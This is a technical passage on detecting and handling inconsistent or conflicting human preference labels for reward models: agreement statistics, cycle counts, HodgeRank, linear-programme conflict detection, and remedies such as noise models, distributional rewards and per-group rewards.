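|---|---|---|
| First chooses long | 60 | 20 |
| First chooses short | 10 | 10 |

The two annotators agree on 70 of the 100 pairs. The first chooses the long response 80% of the time and the second chooses it 70% of the time, so if their choices were independent, they would agree on $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$ of pairs. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore $(0.70 - 0.62)/(1 - 0.62)$, or about 0.21.

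The same labels give a different kappa if we record whether the chosen response appeared on the left or the right. If positions are random, each annotator chooses the left about half the time, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa is 0.40. Both figures are correct, but only the 0.21 also corrects for the agreement expected from a shared preference for long responses.

This form of kappa compares two annotators who judged the same items. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, suits crowdwork better because it works for any number of annotators and allows missing labels.

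Neither statistic separates people with different fixed opinions from people who choose at random. For that, somebody has to ask the same person again. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how to use the answers. Let $q$ be the chance that a particular person chooses A over B, and let $\bar q$ be its average over everyone. Two different people disagree with probability $2\bar q(1-\bar q)$. One person who answers twice, independently each time, disagrees with themselves with average probability $2\,\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$. Subtracting gives

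$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The gap therefore measures only the lasting differences between people. Two populations that both choose A 70% of the time can have very different gaps:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 75% prefer A, 25% prefer B, and everyone slips 10% of the time | 42% | 18% |
| Everyone is alike and chooses A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% |

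Measuring this for a single pair takes many labels. With 100 repeats, the 18% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. But the formula also holds for averages over many pairs, so a developer can instead collect two extra labels on each of a few hundred pairs, one from the original annotator and one from a different annotator. With 500 pairs, the standard error of the gap would be about 3 percentage points.

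People may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are and exaggerates the gap. Leaving some time between repeats helps, as does swapping the two responses' positions on the screen, which also exposes annotators who always choose the left. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) offers a way to avoid exact repeats. A model is trained to predict one person's answers to two different pairs together, then used to predict both answers when the pairs are identical. This needs only two linked labels per person, but its accuracy depends on how well the model extrapolates to repeated pairs.

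A large gap doesn't show why people differ. Annotators who interpret "helpful" differently can each be perfectly consistent, so consistency checks can't detect the difference, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. They suggest interviewing annotators or analysing how different groups respond to the same items.

### Searching for near-duplicates

A dataset may contain repeated items even if nobody planned any. To find these repeats, one can embed each item with a text encoder, collect all pairs whose cosine similarity is above some threshold, and check whether people judged the two items differently. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones.

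A quick way to find contradictory preference labels is to compare their difference vectors, each of which is the winner's features minus the loser's. In the Hopper example with two features, the vectors were (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is −0.98, so the two labels push the reward function in almost opposite directions. The prompts must also match, because a person can reasonably want a long answer to one question and a short answer to another.

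Ghafouri and colleagues tested how the threshold affects the result, using their usual 15-point rule for inconsistency:

| Dataset | Similarity threshold | Pairs found | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.60 | 60,557 | 54.0% |
| PRISM | 0.80 | 46,026 | 54.8% |
| PRISM | 0.90 | 43,933 | 54.9% |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 26,582 | 54.8% |
| PluriHarms | 0.60 | 3,000 | 37.3% |
| PluriHarms | 0.70 | 673 | 35.7% |

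The threshold hardly affects the inconsistency rate here, but the choice of which items to compare affects it a great deal. The main analysis of PRISM also used a threshold of 0.90 but found only 683 pairs, 19.9% of them inconsistent. The larger search probably matched prompts without requiring the responses to match, and a person who gives different scores to two different answers to the same question isn't contradicting themselves. This would also explain why the rate stays at about 55% even when the prompts are identical, since contradictions caused by differences between prompts should become rarer as the prompts become more alike.

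The measured rate also depends on the definition of an inconsistency. Replacing the 15-point rule with twice the standard deviation of each person's own score differences lowered the PRISM rate from 54% to 21%.

A low threshold also produces false positives. At 0.70, the PluriHarms search matched two prompts about student records, although annotators on average rated one of them 23 points more harmful than the other. They evidently saw a difference that the encoder's similarity score largely failed to reflect. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the matches before treating them as contradictions.

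Ghafouri and colleagues describe another measure for datasets with no near-duplicates. It divides the variance of one person's ratings on a single theme, such as privacy, by the variance of equally large random samples of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person is no more consistent within the theme than across all themes. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful annotator can also have a high ratio.

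### Counting cycles

Repeats and near-duplicates can reveal only direct conflicts between two judgements. To find cycles, we need comparisons that connect three or more responses. Suppose a dataset has one label for every pair among five responses, and the responses win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. We can calculate the number of circular triads, which are cycles of three responses, from these totals alone.

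Three responses without a cycle always include exactly one that beats both of the others. A response with $a$ wins beats both others in $a(a-1)/2$ sets of three, so the five responses account for $3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7$ sets without a cycle. There are ten sets of three altogether, so the other three are circular. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the general formula in 1940:

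$$d = \frac{n(n-1)(2n-1)}{12} - \frac{1}{2}\sum a^2$$

In this example, $d = 15 - 12 = 3$. Their coefficient of consistency is $1 - d/d_{\max}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible number of circular triads. It equals $(n^3-n)/24$ if $n$ is odd and $(n^3-4n)/24$ if $n$ is even. Five responses can have at most five circular triads, so the coefficient is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$.

A coefficient of 0.4, which corresponds to three circular triads among five responses, is about what random choices would produce. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for the most cyclic result possible. An annotator who tossed a coin for every pair would average 2.5 circular triads and would have three or more 53% of the time. A perfect ranking of five responses isn't firm evidence of consistency either, because coin-tossing produces one 12% of the time.

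The number of cycles is easy to interpret if one person supplied all ten labels. If ten people supplied one each, the cycles could come from careless answers, from a majority cycle, or from people with consistent but differing preferences who happened to judge different pairs.

The formula also needs a label for every pair. For incomplete data, a standard graph algorithm can sort the items into groups in which a chain of wins leads from each item to every other. Every cycle lies inside one of these groups, and the search is fast even for millions of labels. But finding a cycle often means little, because when each pair has many votes, a few dissenters are enough to put nearly every item in a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied this sorting to human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about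 whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The 60 kinds of pedestrian fell into two groups, of 54 and 6.

### Measuring how cyclic the preferences are

If several people judge each pair, we can measure how large the cyclic part of their preferences is. HodgeRank, which Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues published in 2011, splits the log-odds of preferring one item to another into a part that comes from a reward for each item and a cyclic part that circulates around loops of items.

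Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 62% prefer A to C. The log-odds around the triangle are about 1, 1 and −0.5. Dong and colleagues' cycle sum is therefore 1.5, when any reward function would make it zero. HodgeRank spreads the 1.5 evenly over the three comparisons and assigns the rest to rewards:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Rankable part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
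| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C over A | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of squares | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 reproduce the rankable part exactly. The cyclic part makes up a third of the total sum of squares. That share would be one ninth in the earlier ranking, where 60% of people preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, and 100% in the cycle of two-thirds majorities.

With more items, the method finds the rewards by least squares, usually giving more weight to pairs with more labels. It then divides the remainder into circulation around triangles and around longer loops. If people compare four responses only in a ring (A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A), there are no triangles, so any inconsistency is circulation around the loop of four.

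The cyclic part can be large even without a majority cycle, as in the table's example, where the majorities rank the responses A, B, C. The method also needs several labels per pair, because a single label gives a preference of 0% or 100%, which makes the log-odds infinite. Adding half a vote to each side keeps the log-odds finite, but with only one label per pair the result is mostly noise.

Chance can produce a cyclic part even with more labels. With 20 people per pair, the cycle sum of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.85, so a population with no cyclic part would produce a sum this far from zero about 8% of the time. With 100 people per pair, the standard error falls to 0.38, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

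Chawla and colleagues test a whole dataset against chance in a similar way. They use strong stochastic transitivity, the requirement that the 60% ranking just met. In the HodgeRank example, at least 73% of people would have to prefer A to C, as with the other two pairs, but only 62% do, a shortfall of 11 points. The test has four steps:

1. Rank the items by Borda count and average the shortfall over every set of three, counting sets that meet the requirement as zero.
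2. Fit a curve that converts the difference between two items' Borda counts into a probability of winning. The curve can have any shape as long as a bigger difference never lowers the probability.
3. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of comparisons.
4. Check how often a simulated dataset has an average shortfall as large as the real one.

The researchers applied the test to the choices of seven open-weight language models. Each model repeatedly compared 50 jokes, 50 Moral Machine characters, 50 American cities by population and 50 radioactive isotopes by half-life. In nearly every case, the test rejected the hypothesis that the choices came from a single noisy ranking, including when the researchers kept the prompt wording and option order fixed.

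With this much data, even tiny departures are statistically significant, so the size of the effect is more useful than the significance test. The typical excess shortfall was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. A rejection also doesn't prove that the model has several rankings, because the simulation assumes that the noise depends only on the difference in Borda count. A model with one ranking could also fail the test if it is less certain about obscure cities.

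### Finding the labels that conflict

None of these methods detects conflicts between sums of rewards, which can arise without any cycle. A linear programme can find these conflicts by searching for the weights in Gordan's theorem, which are non-negative numbers, scaled to add up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the difference vectors zero. If such weights exist, the labels with positive weights form a conflict.

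Take five labels and a reward model with two features, the length of a response and the number of examples in it:

| Label | Winner's length compared with loser's | Winner's examples compared with loser's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 words longer | 1 more |
| 2 | 200 words shorter | 1 more |
| 3 | 100 words longer | 2 fewer |
| 4 | 100 words longer | Same |
| 5 | Same | 1 more |

Equal weights on labels 1, 2 and 3 make both columns cancel, so those three conflict, although any two of them are compatible. If the solver uses the simplex method, which stops at a corner of the set of possible solutions, it always returns a minimal conflict, meaning that removing any one label makes the rest satisfiable. The dataset may still contain another conflict with fewer labels.

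Resolving one conflict may leave others. Without label 1, labels 2, 3 and 4 still cancel, with weights in the ratio 2 to 1 to 3. Removing label 2 or label 3 instead lets one reward function satisfy all the remaining labels. We can check every option in this small example, but finding the fewest labels to remove from a large dataset is hard. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that the problem is NP-complete even when the only conflicts are cycles, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

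A practical substitute is to require a margin of 1 on every label and minimise the total shortfall. This is another linear programme, and it usually leaves most labels satisfied. The number of labels that any trained reward model ranks wrongly is also an upper limit on how many must be removed, since removing those labels would resolve every conflict. Bewley and colleagues use this count to decide how to grow their tree-shaped reward functions. The limit isn't always tight, because the Bradley–Terry fit can rank more labels wrongly than necessary, as it did in the example with five people and three responses.

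A dataset can pass this test even if annotators don't agree much. If there are no more labels than features and the difference vectors are linearly independent, some weights fit the labels whatever people chose. A 1965 result by Thomas Cover implies that even with twice as many labels as features, random choices can be satisfied half the time. A reward model with 4,096 features could therefore fit 4,096 coin tosses perfectly and would have an even chance of fitting 8,192. To make the test more informative, the developer can limit the size of the weights, as training does, and run the programme again with randomly chosen winners. If the real labels aren't much easier to fit than the random ones, the test provides little evidence of a shared reward function.

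The programme can't show which label in a conflict is wrong, or whether any is. Labels 1, 2 and 3 might come from three careful people, or from one person with good reasons that the two features don't capture.

### Comparing models on new labels

If a dataset is too large and sparse for exact tests, a developer can train two models on the same labels and compare their predictions on labels that neither has seen. One model gives each response a single reward. The other takes both responses and predicts the choice directly, so it can represent a cycle. If the second model predicts the new labels better, a single reward probably fails to capture some of the preferences in the data.

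The difference may be small. For the cycle of two-thirds majorities, a perfect pairwise model's average loss is only 0.057 lower than that of the best reward function. About 130 new labels would be enough for the difference to reach two standard errors if every label came from such a cycle, but it would take about 2,700 if only one in 20 did. When setting labels aside, the developer should keep all labels on the same pair or prompt together, so that neither model can score well by memorizing training labels. The two models should also be about equally powerful, since a larger network may predict better for reasons unrelated to cycles.

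This comparison detects conflicts only in the pooled preferences. If half the annotators always want A and the other half always want B, the correct pooled prediction is 50%, and both models can predict that. To detect the two groups, the developer needs to know which labels came from the same person. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest giving the model each annotator's ID as an extra input. If each annotator mistakenly picks the wrong option 10% of the time, a model that has learned each person's preference has a loss of 0.325, compared with 0.693 for the pooled model. Shuffling the IDs is a useful control, because any real gain from them should then disappear.

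Some models with annotator-specific parameters are too restricted to detect opposed groups. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) models expert judgements about mental healthcare, giving each expert a personal offset and a slope between 0.5 and 2. The slope can represent an expert as more or less decisive, but it can't reverse a preference. The restriction makes sense there because the goal was to smooth out differences in strictness.

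Learning a separate reward function for each person requires many labels from each. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that a person's weights on $d$ features can be worked out from comparisons that vary in all $d$ directions, which requires at least $d$ comparisons. The proof assumes that we know the exact probability of each choice, but a label records only which option the person chose.

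Chawla and colleagues try to recover several rankings without knowing who made each choice. Their model assumes that each choice comes from one of up to five hidden rankings. Ranking $k$ has probability $\pi_k$, its own score $\theta_{ik}$ for each item $i$, and a probability $\alpha_k$ of tossing a coin instead:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

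In repeated tests that each held out a fifth of the pairs, the mixture predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most cases. The largest gains were on the Moral Machine and isotope data.

The study's only dataset of human choices, from the Moral Machine, split into three rankings. The largest, with a weight of 59%, ranked children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second (26%) instead gave priority to high-status people such as doctors and executives. The third (15%) was harder to interpret. Fitting a single ranking would have hidden the conflict between the first two.

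But several rankings don't always mean several sets of values. In the city population task, the language model DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in another. Only one ranking by population is correct, so these differences reflect confusion about Denver. The mixture also leaves some inconsistency unexplained. For Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine, it found just one ranking, although the test against chance had rejected a single ranking for the same model and task. In simulations with known answers, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse when there were five, when the rankings were very similar, or when most choices were random.

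### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

Some kinds of disagreement leave no trace in anonymous choices between two options, however many labels there are. Suppose 60% of people share a reward function and the other 40% have exactly the opposite tastes. If someone in the first group chooses A over B with probability $q$, someone in the second does so with probability $1-q$, and the pooled preference is

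$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

Now suppose that only 20% of people have the first group's reward function and the other 80% toss a coin. The pooled preference is

$$0.2q + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

Suppose a dataset contains one anonymous choice per person. If two equally large groups have opposite preferences, every pair splits 50/50, as it would if everyone tossed a coin. No test can distinguish these two populations from their choices. Chidambaram and colleagues use this case to prove that such data can't reveal how preferences vary, even with infinitely many people.

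The same problem affects the mixture model of Chawla and colleagues. Two exactly opposite rankings with weights of 60% and 40% fit the data just as well as a single ranking with choices made at random 80% of the time. The method can separate rankings only to the extent that they aren't exact opposites, and otherwise its answer depends on its built-in assumptions. The two main human rankings in the Moral Machine data are close to opposites, so their weights of 59% and 26% are less certain than they look.

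Saravanan and colleagues add the possibility that people see no difference but have to choose anyway. A 50/50 split then has at least three explanations, each of which calls for a different response:

| Explanation | Extra data that would reveal it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices are unsteady | Repeats from the same person | Average over more labels |
| Two groups want opposite things | Repeats from the same person | Treat the groups differently |
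| People think the options are equal | A "no preference" button | Record a tie or ask a better question |

A clear majority doesn't remove the ambiguity. If 70% of the labels favour A, as many as 60% of people may have no preference and choose at random, while the other 40% all choose A. Or everyone may have a firm preference, with 70% for A and 30% for B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses only anonymous choices between two options is wrong at least half the time on one population in some pair like this.

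One way out is to offer three responses and ask for the best. Suppose half the annotators give responses X, Y and Z rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits 50/50, but choices among all three are different:

| Population | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed groups | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone chooses at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Y does badly because neither group puts it first. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues published in 2012. It says that a single choice among three or more options from each of infinitely many people is enough to determine the whole distribution of preferences. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, the theorem has demanding conditions:

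- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula extended to three or more options.
- Extreme weights are rare enough in the population. Most familiar distributions, including the normal distribution, meet this condition.
- The features can vary freely in every direction around zero. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether a response contains a table, doesn't qualify.
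- The options people see are unrelated to their preferences. This can fail when annotators write their own prompts.

Choices among three are necessary only if each person answers once and anonymously, although the paper's subtitle refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences". Several comparisons from the same identifiable person can also reveal the difference, as the repeats do. Rankings of four or more responses, like those OpenAI collected, provide the same information if developers store them whole rather than as separate pairs.

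Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice. When they chose between two options, the best of the models agreed with the two opposed groups' preferences 52% and 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. With three options, agreement rose to 58% for both groups. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76% and 77%, so the third option recovered only a small part of the missing information.

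Response times may also help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a psychological model in which people gather evidence until they reach a threshold and then choose, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference. Under this model, anonymous choices and response times can together be used to estimate the population's average preference, which choices alone can't determine. But the proof assumes everyone has the same threshold, and a cautious annotator may take longer than a hasty one even if their preferences are equally strong.

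### An order of tests for a typical dataset

For a dataset with one label per pair, a sensible order is:

1. Check the raw records for annotator IDs, ties, response times, screen positions and complete rankings. Developers often discard these before training, and they determine which of the other tests are possible.
2. Search for exact repeats and near-duplicates, using several thresholds, and read at least 50 of the matches.
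3. Collect a small set of new labels. Choose 500 pairs at random and get two more labels for each, one from the original annotator and one from somebody else, with a "no preference" option. For another 50 prompts, have 20 people compare all three pairs among three responses. This takes about 4,000 labels in total.
4. Use the 500 pairs to measure lasting disagreement. Use the 50 prompts to count cycles within each person's answers and to estimate the cyclic part of the pooled preferences with HodgeRank. Twenty people are too few to establish a cycle for any one prompt, so compare the average over all 50 with what chance would produce.
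5. Compare a single reward with a general pairwise model on held-out labels from the full dataset. If annotator IDs are available, also compare a pooled model with one that uses them.
6. Run the linear programme on the reward model's own features, with a limit on the weights, and give the conflicting labels to someone who can read the responses and work out what the annotators disagreed about.

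## What can be done when one reward function cannot fit?

The remedy depends on why the labels conflict. If annotators misread the question or made mistakes, better labels or a model that allows for mistakes can remove much of the conflict. If annotators want different things, the developer has to choose a compromise or stop using a single reward for everyone.

### Changing the question

Two people who want the same thing can give opposite labels because one judges the outcome of a clip and the other judges the decisions in it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether the interface can get everyone to judge in the same way. Participants learned a delivery game much like the one in Knox and colleagues' study of regret, and then compared pairs of paths. The researchers tried three changes. Each had one version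 that steered people towards summed reward and another that steered them towards regret:

| Change | People per version | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each path's total reward or regret | 64 and 65 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach people to calculate it beforehand | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded versions asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

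Showing people the reward totals is only a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate them would already have the reward function. Teaching is practical in a simple game but much harder for essays or medical advice, where nobody can add up the reward. Rewording the questions takes almost no effort. It had a small effect on the labels, but reward functions learned from answers to the reworded questions led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the control group's answers.

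Labels that fit the formula better didn't always produce a better agent. When people had learned to judge by summed reward, training on their labels with the summed-reward formula gave comparatively poor results. With larger training sets, labels from people who had learned to judge by regret worked better even with that formula, possibly because those labels also contain information about where the path leads after the clip ends.

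The participants had all learned the same reward function, so they had no values of their own to disagree about. Asking a better question can get people to apply the same standard, but it can't remove differences in what they want.

### Filtering and noise models

A developer who suspects that some annotators are careless can remove them, but a filter may also remove careful people who hold a minority view. Suppose 80% of annotators share one view, 20% hold the opposite view, and everyone picks the wrong option 10% of the time. Members of the larger group agree with the majority's answer 90% of the time and members of the smaller group 10% of the time, so a filter based on agreement removes the whole minority. If the developer instead asks each person the same question twice and filters by consistency, members of both groups give the same answer both times in 82% of cases, so the filter treats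 the groups alike.

Even filtering by self-consistency can change the majority's verdict, as it did for almost a fifth of the PluriHarms prompts.

A noise model keeps everyone's labels but gives less weight to those from unreliable people. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each person's error rate from their answers. If both options start out equally likely to be right, a label from someone with error rate $\epsilon$ has a weight of $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. A label from someone with a 5% error rate has a weight of 2.94, more than seven times the weight of 0.41 for someone with a 40% error rate.

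This works well when there is a right answer. But in the example with two groups, the model would estimate that the minority is wrong 90% of the time and give its labels a weight of −2.2. Every vote from the minority would then count as evidence for the option it rejected. Capping the error rate at 50% prevents this, but gives the minority's votes a weight of zero.

### A very strong penalty

Regularisation also protects a reward model from careless labels, because it makes them harder to memorise. Xue and colleagues found that an unusually strong penalty worked best.

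Their reward model has two parts. An encoder turns each step into a normal distribution over a short list of numbers, $z$, and a decoder turns a random draw from that distribution into a reward. The training loss is

$$\text{preference loss} + \phi\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big)$$

where $s$ and $a$ are the situation and action at that step, and $\mathcal N(0,I)$ is the standard normal distribution. If every step has the standard normal distribution, the penalty is zero and the decoder can't tell any steps apart. The encoder therefore keeps a distinction only if it improves the predictions enough to pay for itself.

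Developers usually make $\phi$ small so that the penalty doesn't outweigh the labels, but Xue and colleagues set it to 100. If $z$ is a single number, moving the mean by 0.1 for every step would then add 0.5 to the loss, while guessing every label at random gives a loss of only 0.69.

They also train several reward models and give more weight to the confident ones. A model with no information about a step tends to return the standard normal distribution, so they measure confidence by the KL divergence from that distribution and make each model's weight proportional to $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. Two models with divergences of 0.5 and 1.5 get weights of 27% and 73%.

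To test the method, they wrote a program that simulated 100 annotators. Each had randomly chosen settings:

- how closely their choices followed the reward
- how much more attention they paid to the end of a clip than to the beginning
- how often they gave the wrong answer, from 0% to 20% of the time
- how similar two clips had to be for them to declare a tie

The researchers added their method to PEBBLE, an existing preference-learning algorithm, and averaged the results over five runs. In Walker, PEBBLE scored about 1,000 with one perfect annotator and about half that with the 100 imperfect ones. The new method recovered almost all of the loss. It also came close to the perfect-annotator result in Cheetah, a simulated running task, and learned to control a four-legged robot that PEBBLE alone couldn't. It nearly matched the perfect-annotator result in two of three robot-arm tasks, pressing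 a button and hammering a nail. In the third, sweeping an object into a hole, it improved on PEBBLE but fell further short of that result.

Increasing the penalty strength $\phi$ from 1 to 10 to 100 raised the score in Cheetah from about 200 to 400 to nearly 600. Replacing the confidence weights with a simple average made training fluctuate severely. The benefit was largest with 100 annotators, smaller with ten, and absent with one.

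All 100 annotators' choices came from the same true reward, although the paper's title refers to "diverse human preferences". The annotators differed only in attention and accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the method copes with noise, but it doesn't test whether the method copes with opposed values. If the annotators had wanted different things, there would have been no single true score to measure the agent against.

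A strong penalty would probably make a reward model ignore real disagreements instead of resolving them. A distinction on which people split 60 to 40 can lower the loss by at most 0.02 per label, compared with 0.49 for one on which 95% agree. A growing penalty therefore removes the contested distinction first.

### Keeping one reward when people really disagree

The simplest compromise is to collect several labels per pair and replace them with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers do this. Taking the majority's choice changes the voting rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the earlier example, three people rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Response A beats both others, so it gets the highest reward instead of B.

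Relabelling makes a majority of 51% look unanimous. In the Pell Grant example, the preferences of the 20% of customers who need the grant disappear from the data. The majority in a small panel may also differ from the majority in the population.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a remedy for near-copies, which can change the winner under the Borda count. The remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so responses in crowded areas count for less. Four identical versions of B each get a quarter of the original weight, and B stays ahead of A however many copies there are. The developer still has to decide how to measure distance between responses.

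Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep the original labels but ask for a larger margin where people are likely to agree. For each pair, they collect $n$ judgements, of which $k$ favour the first response, and calculate

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

The margin $m$ is 1 if the judgements are unanimous, 0.8 if they split nine to one, and 0 if they split evenly. The loss for a label becomes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}} - m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so with a larger margin the model needs a larger gap between the rewards to get the same loss.

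If 90% of labels on a pair favour one response, the ordinary fit predicts 90%, and a margin of 0.8 raises the prediction to 95%. The prediction for an even split does not change. The method therefore reduces the importance of contested pairs only by widening the reward gaps on the others.

Collecting ten human judgements for every pair would be expensive, so the researchers sampled ten from the language model Llama 3 70B instead. They tested the reward model on 150 pairs for which three people had each estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. On the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 prompts with a single right answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799.

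This evidence is modest. With 106 prompts, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.06, although comparing both models on the same prompts removes some of the noise. The three people were also guessing what others would prefer, and ten samples from one language model aren't equivalent to the judgements of ten people. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that synthetic judgements may misrepresent the population and that their method does nothing to protect minority views.

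### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each response's single reward with a range of possible scores, which they call distributional preference learning. In one version, each response has an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the model predicts

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives each response a probability for each of several fixed scores.

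The model can learn the spread because a divisive response wins about half its comparisons whether its rivals are good or bad. A response with an average score of 0 and a spread of 10 has a 46% chance of beating a rival with a fixed score of 1 and a 54% chance of beating one with a fixed score of −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those chances would be 27% and 73%.

The spread can reveal a conflict even if nobody recorded its cause. When the researchers trained the first version on helpfulness labels alone, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the two combined.

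A system can also use the spread to score responses cautiously. Suppose response X has an average score of 2 and a spread of 2, while Y has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5. At the first percentile, X scores −2.7 and Y scores −0.2, so a system that uses the first percentile would choose Y despite its lower average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the same jailbreak prompts as before:

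| Reward model, trained on both kinds of label | Prefers the harmful response | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, using the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, using the first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, using the first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since both new models did worse than the single reward when they used the average. Cautious scoring suits jailbreaks because a harmful answer scores well on one criterion and very badly on the other. For poems or jokes, it would reject anything a few people strongly dislike, however much everyone else enjoys it.

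The version with an average and a spread can't represent a cycle, because the response with the higher average always wins the majority. The version with fixed scores can represent some cycles. But if the scores are independent, three responses can't each beat the next more than about 62% of the time, so it can't represent a cycle of two-thirds majorities.

### Separate rewards for groups or people

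If the dataset records who gave each label, the developer can train a separate reward function for each group of annotators. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group annotators by demographic traits or by patterns in their choices. The system can then show several answers, write one that all the groups can accept, or use the reward function that best matches what the user asked for.

Separate rewards also make it possible to take an average that pooled choices would hide. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with three equally common types of user, who assign these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

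| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If each type chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons and gets the highest pooled reward, even though its average reward is the lowest of the three.

Anonymous labels are not enough to recover that average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that two labels from the same person are enough for an approximate correction to DPO. An exact method exists if every type of user labels every pair, but the paper proves that any exact method of this kind can use only the pairs on which all types agree. If there were five types, each equally likely to prefer either response and independent of the others, they would all agree on only about 6% of pairs. Training a separate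 reward model for each type makes use of the remaining pairs but takes more compute and storage.

Personal reward functions need even more data per person, so developers usually build them from shared parts. If each person's reward is a weighted sum of five common reward functions, the system has to learn only five weights for each new user, and a handful of comparisons can roughly determine them. Halpern and colleagues note the concern that personalised answers may reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see.

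Personal rewards work best when each person receives a separate answer. A robot in a shared kitchen can't follow a different reward function for everyone in the room. Personal rewards also don't help with a cycle in one person's choices, such as the one the Hopper tie-breaker produces.

### Models that compare pairs

Another option is to replace the reward model with a pairwise model, which can represent cyclic preferences. The simplest kind reads both responses together and predicts which one people will prefer. Comparing 64 responses with each other requires 2,016 pairwise predictions. Swapping the order of the two responses in a pair can also change the prediction.

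Zhang and colleagues, who built the cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, avoid both problems with their general preference model. It reads each response once and places it at a point in a plane, or in several planes at once. For responses at $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, the log-odds that people prefer the first are

$$s(i \succ j) = x_i y_j - y_i x_j$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities always add up to 100%.

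If both points are at distance $\rho$ from the centre, the score equals $\rho^2$ times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first to the second, so each response beats any other that is less than half a turn ahead of it. If A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240°, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With $\rho^2 = 0.8$, each of these scores is about $\log 2$, which gives the cycle of two-thirds majorities. If all the points instead lie on the line $y = 1$, the score is $x_i - x_j$, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with $x$ as the reward.

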